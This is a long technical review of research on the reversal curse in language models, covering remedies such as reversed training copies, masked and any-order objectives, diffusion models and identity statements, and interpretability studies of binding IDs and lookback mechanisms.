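The method helps with real facts too, though less. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights from scratch and asked them to name a celebrity given a parent's name, allowing ten attempts. The model trained with reversed copies reached 10.4% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for a standard model trained with the same amount of computation. To limit computation, only 5% of the reversed text kept names whole. This model averaged 47.6% on general benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for the standard model. Reversing the order of random segments instead narrowed that gap to 0.6 points, but accuracy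 on the celebrity task was only 6.6%.

How well a unit of reversal works depends on whether the answer is a name or a description. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on facts about invented celebrities. Whole-name reversal, which keeps each name intact, gave 90% accuracy on names but only 6% on descriptions, because it still reverses descriptions word by word. Reversing the order of random segments of up to 25 tokens gave 99% on names and 70% on descriptions.

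Guo and colleagues chose the units more carefully, using a second language model to cut each sentence into names and phrases. They then trained on the pieces in their original order, in reverse or shuffled. The trained model answered reverse questions almost as accurately as forward ones. When they reversed the text token by token instead, accuracy on reverse questions never exceeded 19%.

These results don't show that a model has learned to reverse facts in general, because a reversed copy contains the fact being tested, in the order the test requires. Lv, Zhang and colleagues, who developed a different remedy, object that such data merely encourages a model to memorise the reversed facts.

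### Predicting tokens in any order

Changing the training objective avoids writing a second copy. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, start from a rule of probability. The probability of a two-token text can be split in two ways:

p(Tom, Mary) = p(Tom) · p(Mary | Tom) = p(Mary) · p(Tom | Mary)

True probabilities always satisfy this equation, but a network's estimates may not. Next-token training improves only the estimates in the first split. A text with D tokens can be predicted in D! orders (about 3.6 million for ten tokens), and ordinary training uses only one of them. Kitouni and colleagues call the resulting mismatch the factorization curse and treat the reversal curse as a special case of it.

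Their remedy is to average the loss over all orders. For the two-token text this gives

L = −½ [log p(Tom) + log p(Mary | Tom)] − ½ [log p(Mary) + log p(Tom | Mary)]

and the last term is exactly what next-token training leaves out. For longer texts, they hide a random share of the tokens and train the model to predict them from the rest. The share varies uniformly between none and all.

BERT, a model from 2018, also learned by filling in hidden tokens, but it hid a fixed 15% of them. Kitouni and colleagues argue that this is too few for names. If each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, a three-token name is completely hidden only 0.3% of the time (0.15³). When only part of the name is hidden, the model can infer it from the rest. If the rate r is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that the whole name is hidden is 25%, the average of r³.

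In a test with random codes, next-token training scored 100% forwards and 0% in reverse, while training with a fixed masking rate scored 21% and 22%. Training with a varying masking rate scored 100% in both directions. It also scored 68% at naming a person from a birth date alone, a task at which training on reversed copies had failed. This makes sense because the varying rate sometimes hides the name and most of the other attributes together. However, the birth-date test used 10,000 people instead of 100,000.

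A model could pass such tests by treating every relation as symmetric, but "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues checked for this with chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C. A model that assumed symmetry could not tell whether A or C comes after B. The model trained with the varying rate again scored 100% in both directions. Training on reversed copies worked equally well if a marker distinguished them from ordinary text. Without a marker, the model gave the wrong neighbour 44% of the time.

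Results on real text were modest. Small models trained on Wikipedia passages with the varying rate correctly answered 7.9% of reverse questions, compared with 4.3% for models trained with next-token prediction, and did slightly worse on forward questions. Models also learn more slowly with this objective. On the biographies, reverse accuracy was still rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

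In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed the training objective while keeping the model the same, which gives cleaner evidence that the objective matters. They used GLM, which can learn either by next-token prediction or by filling in a blank with text visible on both sides. After fine-tuning on name-first facts, the 2-billion-weight version scored 0% in reverse with next-token prediction and 88% with blank-filling. The 10-billion-weight version scored 0% and 74%.

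They then adapted Llama, whose attention normally reaches only earlier tokens, by letting it reach later tokens as well during fine-tuning. Llama's attention has never handled later tokens, so the method gives each one the same position signal as a token equally far behind. The model fills in hidden tokens in about half of the training steps and predicts the next token in the others. After training, attention again reaches only earlier tokens. Reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 68% with 7 billion weights and to 72% with 13 billion.

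These models learned with 15% of tokens hidden, so a fixed rate isn't always the obstacle that Kitouni and colleagues describe. But the method failed on facts that gave the description before the name. When the question gave the name, the method made the right description more probable but hardly increased the number of exact answers. Lv and colleagues suspect this is because models treat many descriptions as possible for one name. On school mathematics problems that required working backwards from the answer, scores rose only from 5.3% to 6.5%.

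### Masked training without changing the model

Pan and colleagues found a way to use masked training without touching attention at all. They put a copy of the text with some tokens hidden in the prompt and train the model to write out the original. For a fact about Daphne Barrington, the training example might be

____ is the director of "A Journey Through Time" → Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time"

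The model still predicts one token at a time. But when it predicts "Daphne", the prompt contains the film title and not the name, so the model has to produce the person's name from the film title. The share of the text that is hidden changes from step to step.

The next table shows their scores on reverse questions, in per cent. All rows use Llama 3.1 8B except the last, which uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model of the same size.

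| Training | Name-first facts | Description-first facts | Biographies | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 28.2 |
| With same-order paraphrases | 0.4 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 39.6 |
| With reversed copies, names whole | 12.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 42.5 |
| Masked copy in the prompt | 94.9 | 92.3 | 59.8 | 93.0 |
| LLaDA | 91.3 | 79.0 | 69.6 | 77.8 |

Masked training worked even for the descriptions on which Lv and colleagues had failed, though this score also gives credit for partly correct answers. Training on reversed copies did much worse here than in the experiments of Golovneva and colleagues, who reached 90% on names with a different Llama model, so the table may understate how well reversed copies can work.

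### Why diffusion language models suffer less

A diffusion language model such as LLaDA starts with every token hidden and fills in the text over several steps, in any order. Its training is essentially the varying-rate objective of Kitouni and colleagues on a large scale, so it seems to succeed because it was trained to predict A from B.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out a gap in that explanation. Training on "Tom married Mary" includes filling in "____ married Mary", where the missing name comes before Mary. This doesn't obviously help the model answer a reverse question such as "Mary's husband is ____", where the missing name comes after Mary.

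The proposed answer is that the model stores the link in a form that doesn't depend on position. In a one-layer model, Mary's contribution to the score for "Tom" at the gap is

α · W[Mary, Tom]

where W[Mary, Tom] is the weight for predicting Tom from Mary, as in the toy matrix, and α is how much attention the gap pays to her. In most current models, position affects only the attention. The gap may pay more or less attention to Mary depending on where she stands, but the weight it retrieves is the same.

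When the model fills in "____ married Mary", the gradient for this weight is

∂L/∂W[Mary, Tom] = −α (1 − p(Tom))

which is always negative, so training raises the weight. Take the four names of the toy example again, with all weights at zero, an attention of 0.5 and a learning rate of 1. One step raises W[Mary, Tom] by 0.375 and lowers Mary's other three weights by 0.125 each. Leaving aside what the other tokens contribute, the probability of Tom rises from 25% to 30%. If the gap in the reverse question pays Mary an attention of only 0.3, the probability there still rises to 28%, although the model has never seen that order.

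The transfer works only if the gap also attends to Mary in the reverse question. For RoPE, the position scheme in LLaDA and many other models, the paper proves that the two attention scores tend to rise and fall together. However, the proof assumes a statistical pattern in the vectors that may not hold in real models.

A better test changed only the position scheme. The researchers trained one-layer models on pairs of letters in a fixed order, then tested them in the opposite order. With ten-token sequences, every version scored at least 98% in the trained order. In reverse, a scheme that mixes position into the stored content scored 11.5%, RoPE scored 43.1%, and ALiBi, which only adds a distance bias to the attention score, scored 99.8%. This ranking matches the theory's prediction. An ordinary next-token model scored 0% in reverse.

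The advantage also holds in large models. After fine-tuning on parents and children in one order, LLaDA scored 44–48% in reverse, Llama 3.1 scored 7–16%, and two Qwen models scored at most 3%. On a set of general facts, LLaDA reached 81.5% and the others stayed below 3%. In LLaDA, training in one order also shifted the weights in a direction that helped with the reverse order, as the theory predicts. The theory does not explain how a model learns that "husband" is the inverse of "wife", or when it should not reverse a statement.

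Diffusion models can still show the reversal curse. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the diffusion model LLaDA on facts of the form "A's parent is B". It then answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time, but "Who is B's child?" 47% of the time and "Whose parent is B?" 25% of the time. On reversed questions about companies and their chief executives, it scored about 0.3%. Hiding whole names at once and adding a few hundred examples of reversed facts and inverse relations raised these scores by only one to three percentage points.

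One likely reason is that He and colleagues hid only the answer when they taught the model to answer questions, so for 50 rounds they trained it to produce B from A and never A from B. The model may also have overfitted to a single question format, since it scored just 24% on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as the trained question.

### Two entries for one fact

Coda-Forno and colleagues asked whether a model that can reverse facts after masked training stores each fact once and can use it in both directions, or stores the reverse as well. They compared BERT-style training with the method of Pan and colleagues on several datasets. The simplest has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, and each fact is three tokens long. The models saw nearly all the facts in both orders during training and were tested on the reverse of 200 facts that had appeared in only one.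 Another dataset contains comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and a third uses the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues.

Models trained with standard next-token prediction scored close to zero throughout. This is surprising for the simple dataset, because Wang and Sun's models learned to reverse facts from next-token training when each entity had its own vector. Those models had at least 2,500 entities to learn from, but neither study shows whether the number of entities explains the different results.

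The table shows percentage accuracy on reverse questions. In the last column, the source was always visible, so neither method trained the model to predict it.

| Dataset | BERT-style masking | Masked copy in the prompt | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The two middle columns don't compare the methods fairly on the last two datasets, because BERT-style masking used a BERT model with 340 million weights, while the other method used Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The zeros are more informative, because they show that processing both names together, with attention running in both directions, didn't help with reversal unless the model also had to predict the source.

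The same holds in the trained order. When Coda-Forno and colleagues hid the source (A) and the relation (>) during training but never the target (B), a BERT-style model scored 0% at completing "A > ____", although it had seen B in every training example and needed it to predict A. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning chat models by scoring only the answer, as many companies do, could leave the models unable to produce information they have seen only in questions.

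On the simple facts, BERT-style training succeeded reliably only when it sometimes hid the source and sometimes hid the target for the model to predict.

The models had learned more than an association between two names. They never completed "glon are more dangerous than ____" with "femp", which would have falsely reversed the comparison they were trained on.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then recorded activations in the models' MLP layers at the answer position, once for "A > ____" and once for the reverse, "B < ____". A single shared entry should produce similar activations for both questions. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two and averaged it over 20 facts.

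A fact and its reverse were far apart with both training methods. In the BERT-style model, the reverse was about as far away as an unrelated fact. In the other model, facts with the same source were closer to each other than a fact was to its reverse.

Two distant points could still be connected in a regular way. In some models, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen", and reversal might be a constant step of this kind. To find out, Coda-Forno and colleagues computed

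Δ_reverse = fact 1 − reverse of fact 1

Δ_other = fact 1 − fact 2

where fact 2 shared the source, shared the relation, or was unrelated. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary between two groups, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. After training with a masked copy in the prompt, the probe could not distinguish a reversal from a jump to an unrelated fact. In the BERT-style model, it mostly confused reversals with jumps to another fact about the same source.

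Both tests suggest that the model stores a separate entry for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that the probe could have missed a nonlinear link. It could also have missed some linear links, such as a rotation that moves each fact by a different step.

The distances are also weaker evidence than they look. Smolensky's tensor product stores a pair in a single matrix, and querying it with either member returns the other, yet the two returned vectors can be at right angles. So a single shared store could also produce very different activations for the two questions.

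The theory of diffusion models gives a separate reason to expect two entries. In this theory, the weight W[Mary, Tom] is shared across positions, so the model can use it wherever Mary appears in the sentence, but the forward fact depends on a different weight, W[Tom, Mary]. Masked training raises W[Mary, Tom] when it hides Tom and W[Tom, Mary] when it hides Mary, so a single sentence is enough to train both. This also fits the zeros in the table, since a model that never has to predict Tom gets no training that would raise W[Mary, Tom].

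A model can therefore pass the two-way test without storing one fact that produces both answers. The difference would matter when a fact changes, because a model with two entries could learn that Tom Smith has remarried and still answer "Tom Smith" to "Who is Mary Stone's husband?" In Kim and colleagues' successful model, an edit carried over to related facts. Trying the same edit after masked training would test for separate entries more directly than comparing activations.

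## Adding statements that map each name to itself

Ma and colleagues tried to make facts reversible without training the model to predict the source from the target, as the remedies covered so far do. They added statements such as "The name of Bob is Bob", which carry no information about who is married to whom, to facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". Lin, Chen and Xu had introduced such statements, called an identity bridge, to help models chain two facts by linking each entity's representation as an answer to its representation as a subject.

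### The one-layer model

Ma and colleagues proved that the method works in a one-layer transformer. The model reads a name x and a relation r, such as "Alice" and "husband", and gives each possible answer y the score

score(y | x, r) = ½ W[x, y] + ½ W[r, y]

W works like the earlier toy matrix, with added rows for the relations. The halves appear because Ma and colleagues fixed the attention to weight the name and the relation equally.

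Each name has a one-hot vector, and so does "husband". The vector for "wife" is the negative of the one for "husband", so a question about a wife subtracts the husband row instead of adding it. The identity relation, "the name of", has a zero vector, so it adds nothing.

The model doesn't store W directly. Each entry is the dot product of two learned vectors,

W[x, y] = vₓ · o_y

where vₓ represents x when the model reads it and o_y represents y when the model predicts it. This matters because one vector affects many entries. The forward fact pulls Alice's reading vector towards Bob's prediction vector. The identity statements pull each person's reading vector towards the same person's prediction vector. Bob's reading vector can therefore end up close to Alice's prediction vector, although the model never had to predict Alice from Bob. In a single matrix like the one Zhu and colleagues analysed,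 training on "Bob is Bob" would lower all the other entries in Bob's row equally, and Alice would stay tied with every other woman.

Many sets of vectors fit the training data, but only some connect Bob to Alice. Huang, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) that gradient descent on a model of this kind favours short vectors. Among the solutions that get every training answer right by a fixed margin, it tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of W. When the vectors are as short as the scores allow, this norm equals half their total squared length.

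### An example with two couples

Suppose Alice is married to Bob, and Carol is married to Dave. Let g be Alice's score minus Carol's score in Bob's row. The relation changes both women's scores equally, so the model can name Bob's wife only if g is positive.

The forward facts require Alice's row to favour Bob over Dave by a margin, which we can set to 1. They require nothing of Bob's row. The part of the norm that distinguishes the couples is then at least

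1 + |g|

which is smallest when g is 0. In the full solution, Bob's row contains only zeros, and Alice and Carol tie when the question is about Bob's wife.

The identity statements add two requirements. Alice's row must favour Alice over Carol, and Bob's row must favour Bob over Dave.

| | Alice over Carol | Bob over Dave |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's row** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bob's row** | g | 1 |

For g between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm of this small matrix is

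√(4 + (1 − g)²)

It is 2.24 when g is 0 and 2 when g is 1, so leaving the reverse entry empty now gives a higher value than filling it. If all four entries are 1, a single direction can serve for both Alice and Bob.

The full solution stops short of 1 because the model must still answer "Bob" and not "Alice" when asked for Bob's own name. With two couples, g comes to about 0.44. These are the weights, leaving out the factor of ½:

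| | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Carol** | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Bob** | −0.14 | −0.58 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| **Dave** | −0.58 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.86 |
| **husband** | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

To find Bob's wife, the model subtracts the husband row from Bob's row. Alice scores 0.86, Carol 0.42, Bob −0.14 and Dave −1.14, so the model correctly answers Alice.

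Ma and colleagues proved both results for two or more couples, provided there is a single best solution. They also trained the model on ten pairs. With forward facts alone, it ranked the correct reverse answers no better than before training. When they added identity statements, it generalised to all the reverse questions, and its weights matched the predicted pattern.

The proof depends on the assumption that the vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband". On its own, Bob's row favours Bob (0.86) over Alice (−0.14). If "wife" had a separate vector that training never used, the model would answer that Bob's wife is Bob. The identity statements link Bob to Alice in particular, but the model needs the assumption to pick a wife from among the women.

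### Tests on Llama

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights on 100 couples, which they made by pairing real first names at random. They did the same with 100 parent-child pairs. For each couple, the training data contained three statements, worded as questions with answers:

| Statement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is Bob | Forward fact, repeated six times |
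| The wife of Alice's husband is Alice | Identity statement for Alice |
| The name of Bob is Bob | Identity statement for Bob |

In the test, the model had to name Bob's wife. Accuracy stayed near 0% after training on forward facts alone but rose to nearly 50% with the identity statements, both for couples and for parents and children. The abstract in the ICLR conference listing gives 40%. Either figure is far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 wives.

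The result is sensitive to the training set-up. Ma and colleagues tried several learning rates and weight decays and used the best. They also kept the statements about each couple in the same training batch. Repeating the forward facts helped a lot. The next table shows how reverse accuracy varied with weight decay.

| Weight decay | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
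| Reverse accuracy (%) | 12 | 50 | 48 | 55 | 43 | 42 | 33 |

The theory predicts some benefit from weight decay, which also favours a small nuclear norm. It doesn't explain why accuracy falls again at higher weight decay. Kim and colleagues' models also learned reversal only with enough weight decay.

Name length mattered even more. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers such as "34", about 50% for two-token names such as "Sophia", and only 10% for three-token names such as "Catalina". Numbers differ from names in more than length, but the drop between two and three tokens fits Wang and Sun's finding that names are an obstacle to reversal. Full names usually have more than three tokens, so the method may not help much with facts about most real people.

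A model can also learn to copy a name instead of reversing the relation. In "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", the answer already appears in the question, so a model that learns to copy it will output "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. Within a few training steps, Llama did this nearly every time. The rate fell to about 10% over the first 200 steps, then slowly rose again. Ma and colleagues attribute much of the gap between 50% and 100% to this shortcut.

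### Whether the training data teaches reversal

Ma and colleagues claim that their method is the first to overcome the reversal curse in next-token models without reversing the training data or changing how the models are trained. Llama never learned to reverse facts with the plain wording, "The name of Alice is Alice", for which this claim would be strongest. By the end of training with that wording, it gave Bob as the name of Bob's wife about 60% of the time.

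The wording that works is "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice." Since Alice's husband is Bob, this is the reversed fact, "The wife of Bob is Alice", with a description in place of Bob's name. Anyone could complete the sentence without knowing who Bob is, so it doesn't show who is married to whom. But it trains the model to produce Alice's name after "the wife of" and a phrase that refers to Bob. To complete the reversed fact, the model only has to infer that "Bob" can replace "Alice's husband".

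This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a model must predict the source during training to reverse a fact. The plain wording meets that condition too, because the model has to predict "Alice", so the condition is not sufficient. The prompt must also connect the answer to Bob in some way.

In the one-layer model, the two wordings are equivalent because "wife" and "husband" cancel out, leaving only Alice. The two wordings have very different effects on Llama, which suggests that this cancellation doesn't happen there, or at least not well enough to be useful.

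With these statements added, the model seems to work more by analogy than by applying a rule about marriage. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a property, since both have the name Bob. The model learns that "Alice's husband" has another property, a wife called Alice, and transfers it to "Bob". Ma and colleagues proved that in their one-layer model the reversal task is equivalent to an analogy task of this kind.

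Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied such transfers directly in *Feature Resemblance*. They found that training on shared properties brings the vectors for two entities closer together, so that what the model learns about one also applies to the other. Success depended on the order of training. GPT-2 transferred properties perfectly when it learned everything together or learned the shared properties first, but less than 1% of the time when it learned only at the end that the two entities shared a property. For Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, the success rates in these three cases were 84%, 75% and 34%. The proof for training on everything together also requires the shared properties to appear more often than the one to be transferred. This may be why Ma and colleagues got better results by repeating "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", though Xu and colleagues did not test reversal.

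Transfer of this kind doesn't require a valid inference. Huang and colleagues taught five models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, the home cities of invented people and the languages of a fifth of them. The models then inferred the languages of the others. In further tests, the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages, or unrelated facts such as a person's profession and favourite colour. They ranked the expected answer among ten candidates, with 0 for first place. The average rank was 0.00–0.13 for the true pairings and 0.15–4.55 for the false or arbitrary ones; guessing would average 4.5. The models usually learned the invented associations too, but less reliably. A model would make the same kind of mistake if it treated everyone called Bob as Alice's husband.

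### What this implies about relations as directions

Ma and colleagues justify making "wife" the negative of "husband" by citing word vectors, where a relation is often a roughly constant step, like the one from "man" to "king". Dai (2020), in *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result*, showed that if every relation is a fixed step between vectors, an inverse relation must be the negative step, because taking both steps returns to the starting vector.

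The same arithmetic rules out some relations. "Spouse of" is its own inverse, so its vector would have to equal its own negative. Only the zero vector does, and adding it would make Alice her own spouse. *RotatE* (2019) notes that this problem affects every symmetric relation. "The day after" fails for a similar reason, since seven equal steps would have to lead back to the start.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* that models can name a country's capital or put a verb in the past tense largely by adding a fixed vector. But when Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested 47 relations in GPT-J for *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, adding a fixed vector to the subject's vector reproduced the model's answers poorly. Multiplying the subject's vector by a matrix and then adding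 a vector worked for about half of the relations, but not for others, such as a company's chief executive.

In the family experiment by Kim and colleagues, fixed steps fitted only "husband" and "wife", even in the model whose matrices fitted all eight relations. Ma and colleagues' main example, husband and wife, is therefore the one that a fixed step fits best, although their results for parents and children were about as good.

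A relation that only adds a row of scores also changes each answer's score by the same amount whoever the question is about. Suppose that Bob's boss is Alice and his doctor is Mary, while Tom's boss is Mary and his doctor is Alice. The one-layer model can't get all four facts right. The scores of the four correct answers add up to the sum of the entries of Bob, Tom, "boss" and "doctor" for both women. Swapping Alice and Mary in every answer gives the same total, so the correct answers can't all score higher than the wrong ones. A bilinear store avoids this problem because its relation matrix acts on the person and the answer together.

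In Lin, Chen and Xu's one-layer model, relations likewise mainly selected a set of possible answers, and the entity determined the particular answer. Accuracy on two-step questions fell steadily as the number of relations rose from one to nine, and larger transformers showed the same decline. Ma and colleagues tested only one relation and its inverse at a time, so their method may also work less well when each person has many relations.

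They also didn't measure whether "husband" and "wife" point in opposite directions inside Llama. The 50% accuracy doesn't show that these directions are opposite, because the wording that achieved it trains the model on "wife" questions directly. The plain wording, which relies much more on the two relations being opposites, failed.

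## How directions mark which items belong together in a prompt

The evidence that directions act as variables is much stronger for facts in the prompt than for facts in the weights. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that models add vectors called binding IDs to the items in a prompt to mark which ones belong together.

Their main task used prompts stating, for example, that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where one of them lives. On Feng and Steinhardt's account, it does this in four steps:

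1. It gives each pair of a person and a country a label, which doesn't depend on who the person is or which country it is.
2. At the position of each name, it stores the name together with the pair's label.
3. At the position of each country, it stores the country together with the same label.
4. When a question names Bob, it retrieves the country whose label matches his.

The model combines an item and its label by adding two vectors. For an entity e (here a person), an attribute a (a country) and a label k, the stored vectors are

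Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

where f represents the item and b the label. Alice becomes f_E(Alice) + b_E(1), and France becomes f_A(France) + b_A(1). The vectors b_E(1) and b_A(1) don't have to be equal, as long as the model can match them later. If this account is right, the label works like a variable, because b_E(1) is the same whether the first person is Alice or anyone else.

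### Replacing and moving activations

Feng and Steinhardt tested the account by activation patching in a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. They saved the model's activations on the prompt about Alice and Bob and on a prompt with other names and countries, say Carol in Italy and Dave in Japan. They then replaced the first prompt's activations for "France", at every layer, with the second prompt's activations for "Italy". They kept the first prompt's other activations fixed so that the change could not affect the activations for later words. Then they asked the model about each person.

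The account predicts that the model will now place Alice in Rome, because Italy carries label 1, as France did. It did, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. If the vector for Italy had recorded that it belonged to Carol, nothing would have linked it to Alice. When the researchers replaced both the name and the country, the model answered correctly about Carol and did not clearly favor any answer about Alice.

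Feng and Steinhardt tested a simpler explanation, that the model pairs each name with the nearest country. LLaMA applies position information inside attention, so researchers can change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two names past each other until the names had swapped places, and did the same with the countries. Moving the names made almost no difference. Moving a country later made the model slightly more likely to choose it, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards later words, and most of their accuracy figures correct for it.

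The label may still depend on the order in which the prompt introduces the items. In 2024, Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui found a small set of directions that encode this order. Changing an entity's activation along these directions makes the model pair that entity with a different attribute, according to a summary in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026). This is compatible with the position test because the model computes the order while processing the prompt and stores it in the vector, so moving the vector afterwards doesn't change the label.

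### Exchanging the labels

The most direct test changes the labels and leaves the names and countries alone. Researchers can't observe b_A(1) by itself, but they can estimate the difference between two labels, because the country cancels out:

Γ_A(a, 2) − Γ_A(a, 1) = b_A(2) − b_A(1)

Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference by averaging over 500 samples. Adding it to the vector for France and subtracting it from the vector for Thailand should exchange the two countries' labels, so that France is paired with Bob. They did the same with the people's labels. As a control, they repeated each exchange with random vectors of the same length. The table shows how often the model answered according to the original pairing.

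| Labels exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person | Same exchange with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 1.00 |

The score compares only the two answers that fit the prompt, so a model that had lost the pairing would score about 0.5. A score near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of labels restores the original pairing, and accuracy recovers. This pattern would be hard to explain if the directions merely correlated with the right answer.

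The labels also pass the two-way test. In prompts that linked a name, a country and a hobby, the model could use any two to find the third. Swapping labels reduced accuracy from at least 0.99 to at most 0.03 in every case.

A variable should also keep its meaning across tasks. The directions for a source's authority, described earlier, largely failed this test, but binding IDs did much better. Feng and Steinhardt removed the label differences from prompts with three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then inserted differences estimated on other tasks.

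| Source of the labels | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| Same task | 0.88 |
| All people listed before all countries | 0.87 |
| People and foods | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

Guessing would score 0.33. The labels from biographies were the least useful, perhaps because a biography spreads the attribute over many tokens. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families. Swapping labels worked more reliably in larger models.

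### Why close labels are confused

Binding IDs vary continuously rather than forming a fixed list of separate symbols. Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs the same binding ID in a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights, then added new IDs made by mixing known differences between IDs in various proportions. Many of these mixtures worked, including some well outside the range of the original IDs. Accuracy depended on the distance between the two new IDs. It was about 50% when they were close, which is what guessing between the two pairs would give, and consistently high when they were far apart.

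A simple calculation shows why this could happen if attention compares the labels. Suppose that each label is a vector of length one, that the score for a match is ten times the dot product, and that the two labels are at an angle θ. The share of attention that goes to the right item is then

1 / (1 + exp(−10(1 − cos θ)))

This is more than 99.9% at 90 degrees, 79% at 30 degrees and 54% at 10 degrees. In a database, by contrast, employee number 17 is no easier to confuse with 18 than with 9,000.

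A continuous label can still lead to a discrete answer. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied longer texts in which each person had several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. In Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion weights, they found labels arranged in a grid. One direction tracked which person an attribute belonged to, and another tracked its relation to that person, so the second person's current home, for example, had its own cell.

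They moved an attribute's activation across this grid and asked the model about it. The attribute's score was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly with distance from the centre, but the model's answer switched at the border between cells. Changing activations along random directions had little or no effect on accuracy. Digital circuits also get discrete values from continuous ones, by treating a range of voltages as a 1, but they restore the voltage at each step so that small errors don't build up. Neither study tested whether language models do anything similar with labels.

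Dai and colleagues found two further differences from ordinary symbols. Relations with similar meanings had similar labels, so the labels were not fully independent of content. The grid also shifted between subject areas, so a mapping learned on one kind of text often decoded the labels poorly on another until the researchers corrected for the average shift. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Feng and Steinhardt's successful transfer between tasks, because they transferred differences between labels, and a shift common to all labels would cancel out. However, Dai and colleagues estimated a separate shift for each cell, so the shift may differ between cells.

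### A task solved without binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which the model seems to bind items differently. The prompt listed two answer options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review. The model had to give the letter of the option that described the review.

The researchers took activations from a prompt with the letters swapped and copied only those for the end of each option, such as the "ative" of "Negative" and the space after it, into the original prompt. These characters and their place in the list were the same in both prompts. Copying the activations almost completely reversed the model's answers. It should have changed nothing if the vectors held only the word and an order label, which suggests that the vector for "Negative" contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

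The original LLaMA model couldn't do this task, so the experiment used Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter model with further training in following instructions. The change of mechanism could therefore come from the task, the extra training or both.

### Pointers and addresses

Feng and Steinhardt showed that labels affect the answer, but not how a model uses them to retrieve it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds.

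"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" describes a step called a lookback, in which the model makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be useful later. The other, the pointer, goes to the position where the model needs that information. Attention turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. When they match, the model copies the information stored beside the address.

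To find Carla's drink, the model first uses the labels for Carla and the cup to retrieve the drink's label, which marks the drink as the second one in the story. It then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested this by running the model on a second story with new drinks and with the characters and containers in the opposite order. The correct answer was now "tea", the first drink in the story. They copied the activation at the end of the second prompt into the same place in the first and looked at how the answer changed. If the activation contained the word "tea", the model should output "tea". If it contained only a pointer to the first drink, the model should retrieve the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which was not the correct answer to either prompt.

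Copying the activation from layers 34 through 52 made the model output "beer", and copying it from after layer 56 made the model output "tea". The model therefore first holds a pointer to the word, then replaces it with the word itself a few layers later.

Another experiment showed that the pointer and the address come from the same source. Changing the labels on the characters and containers had little effect on the answer when the model could recompute the rest of its activations, because the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. When the researchers held the drinks' activations fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink.

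Each test used 80 pairs of stories about which the model had already answered questions correctly. Each story had only two characters, so a label only had to distinguish "first" from "second". The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the scheme would work with many characters.

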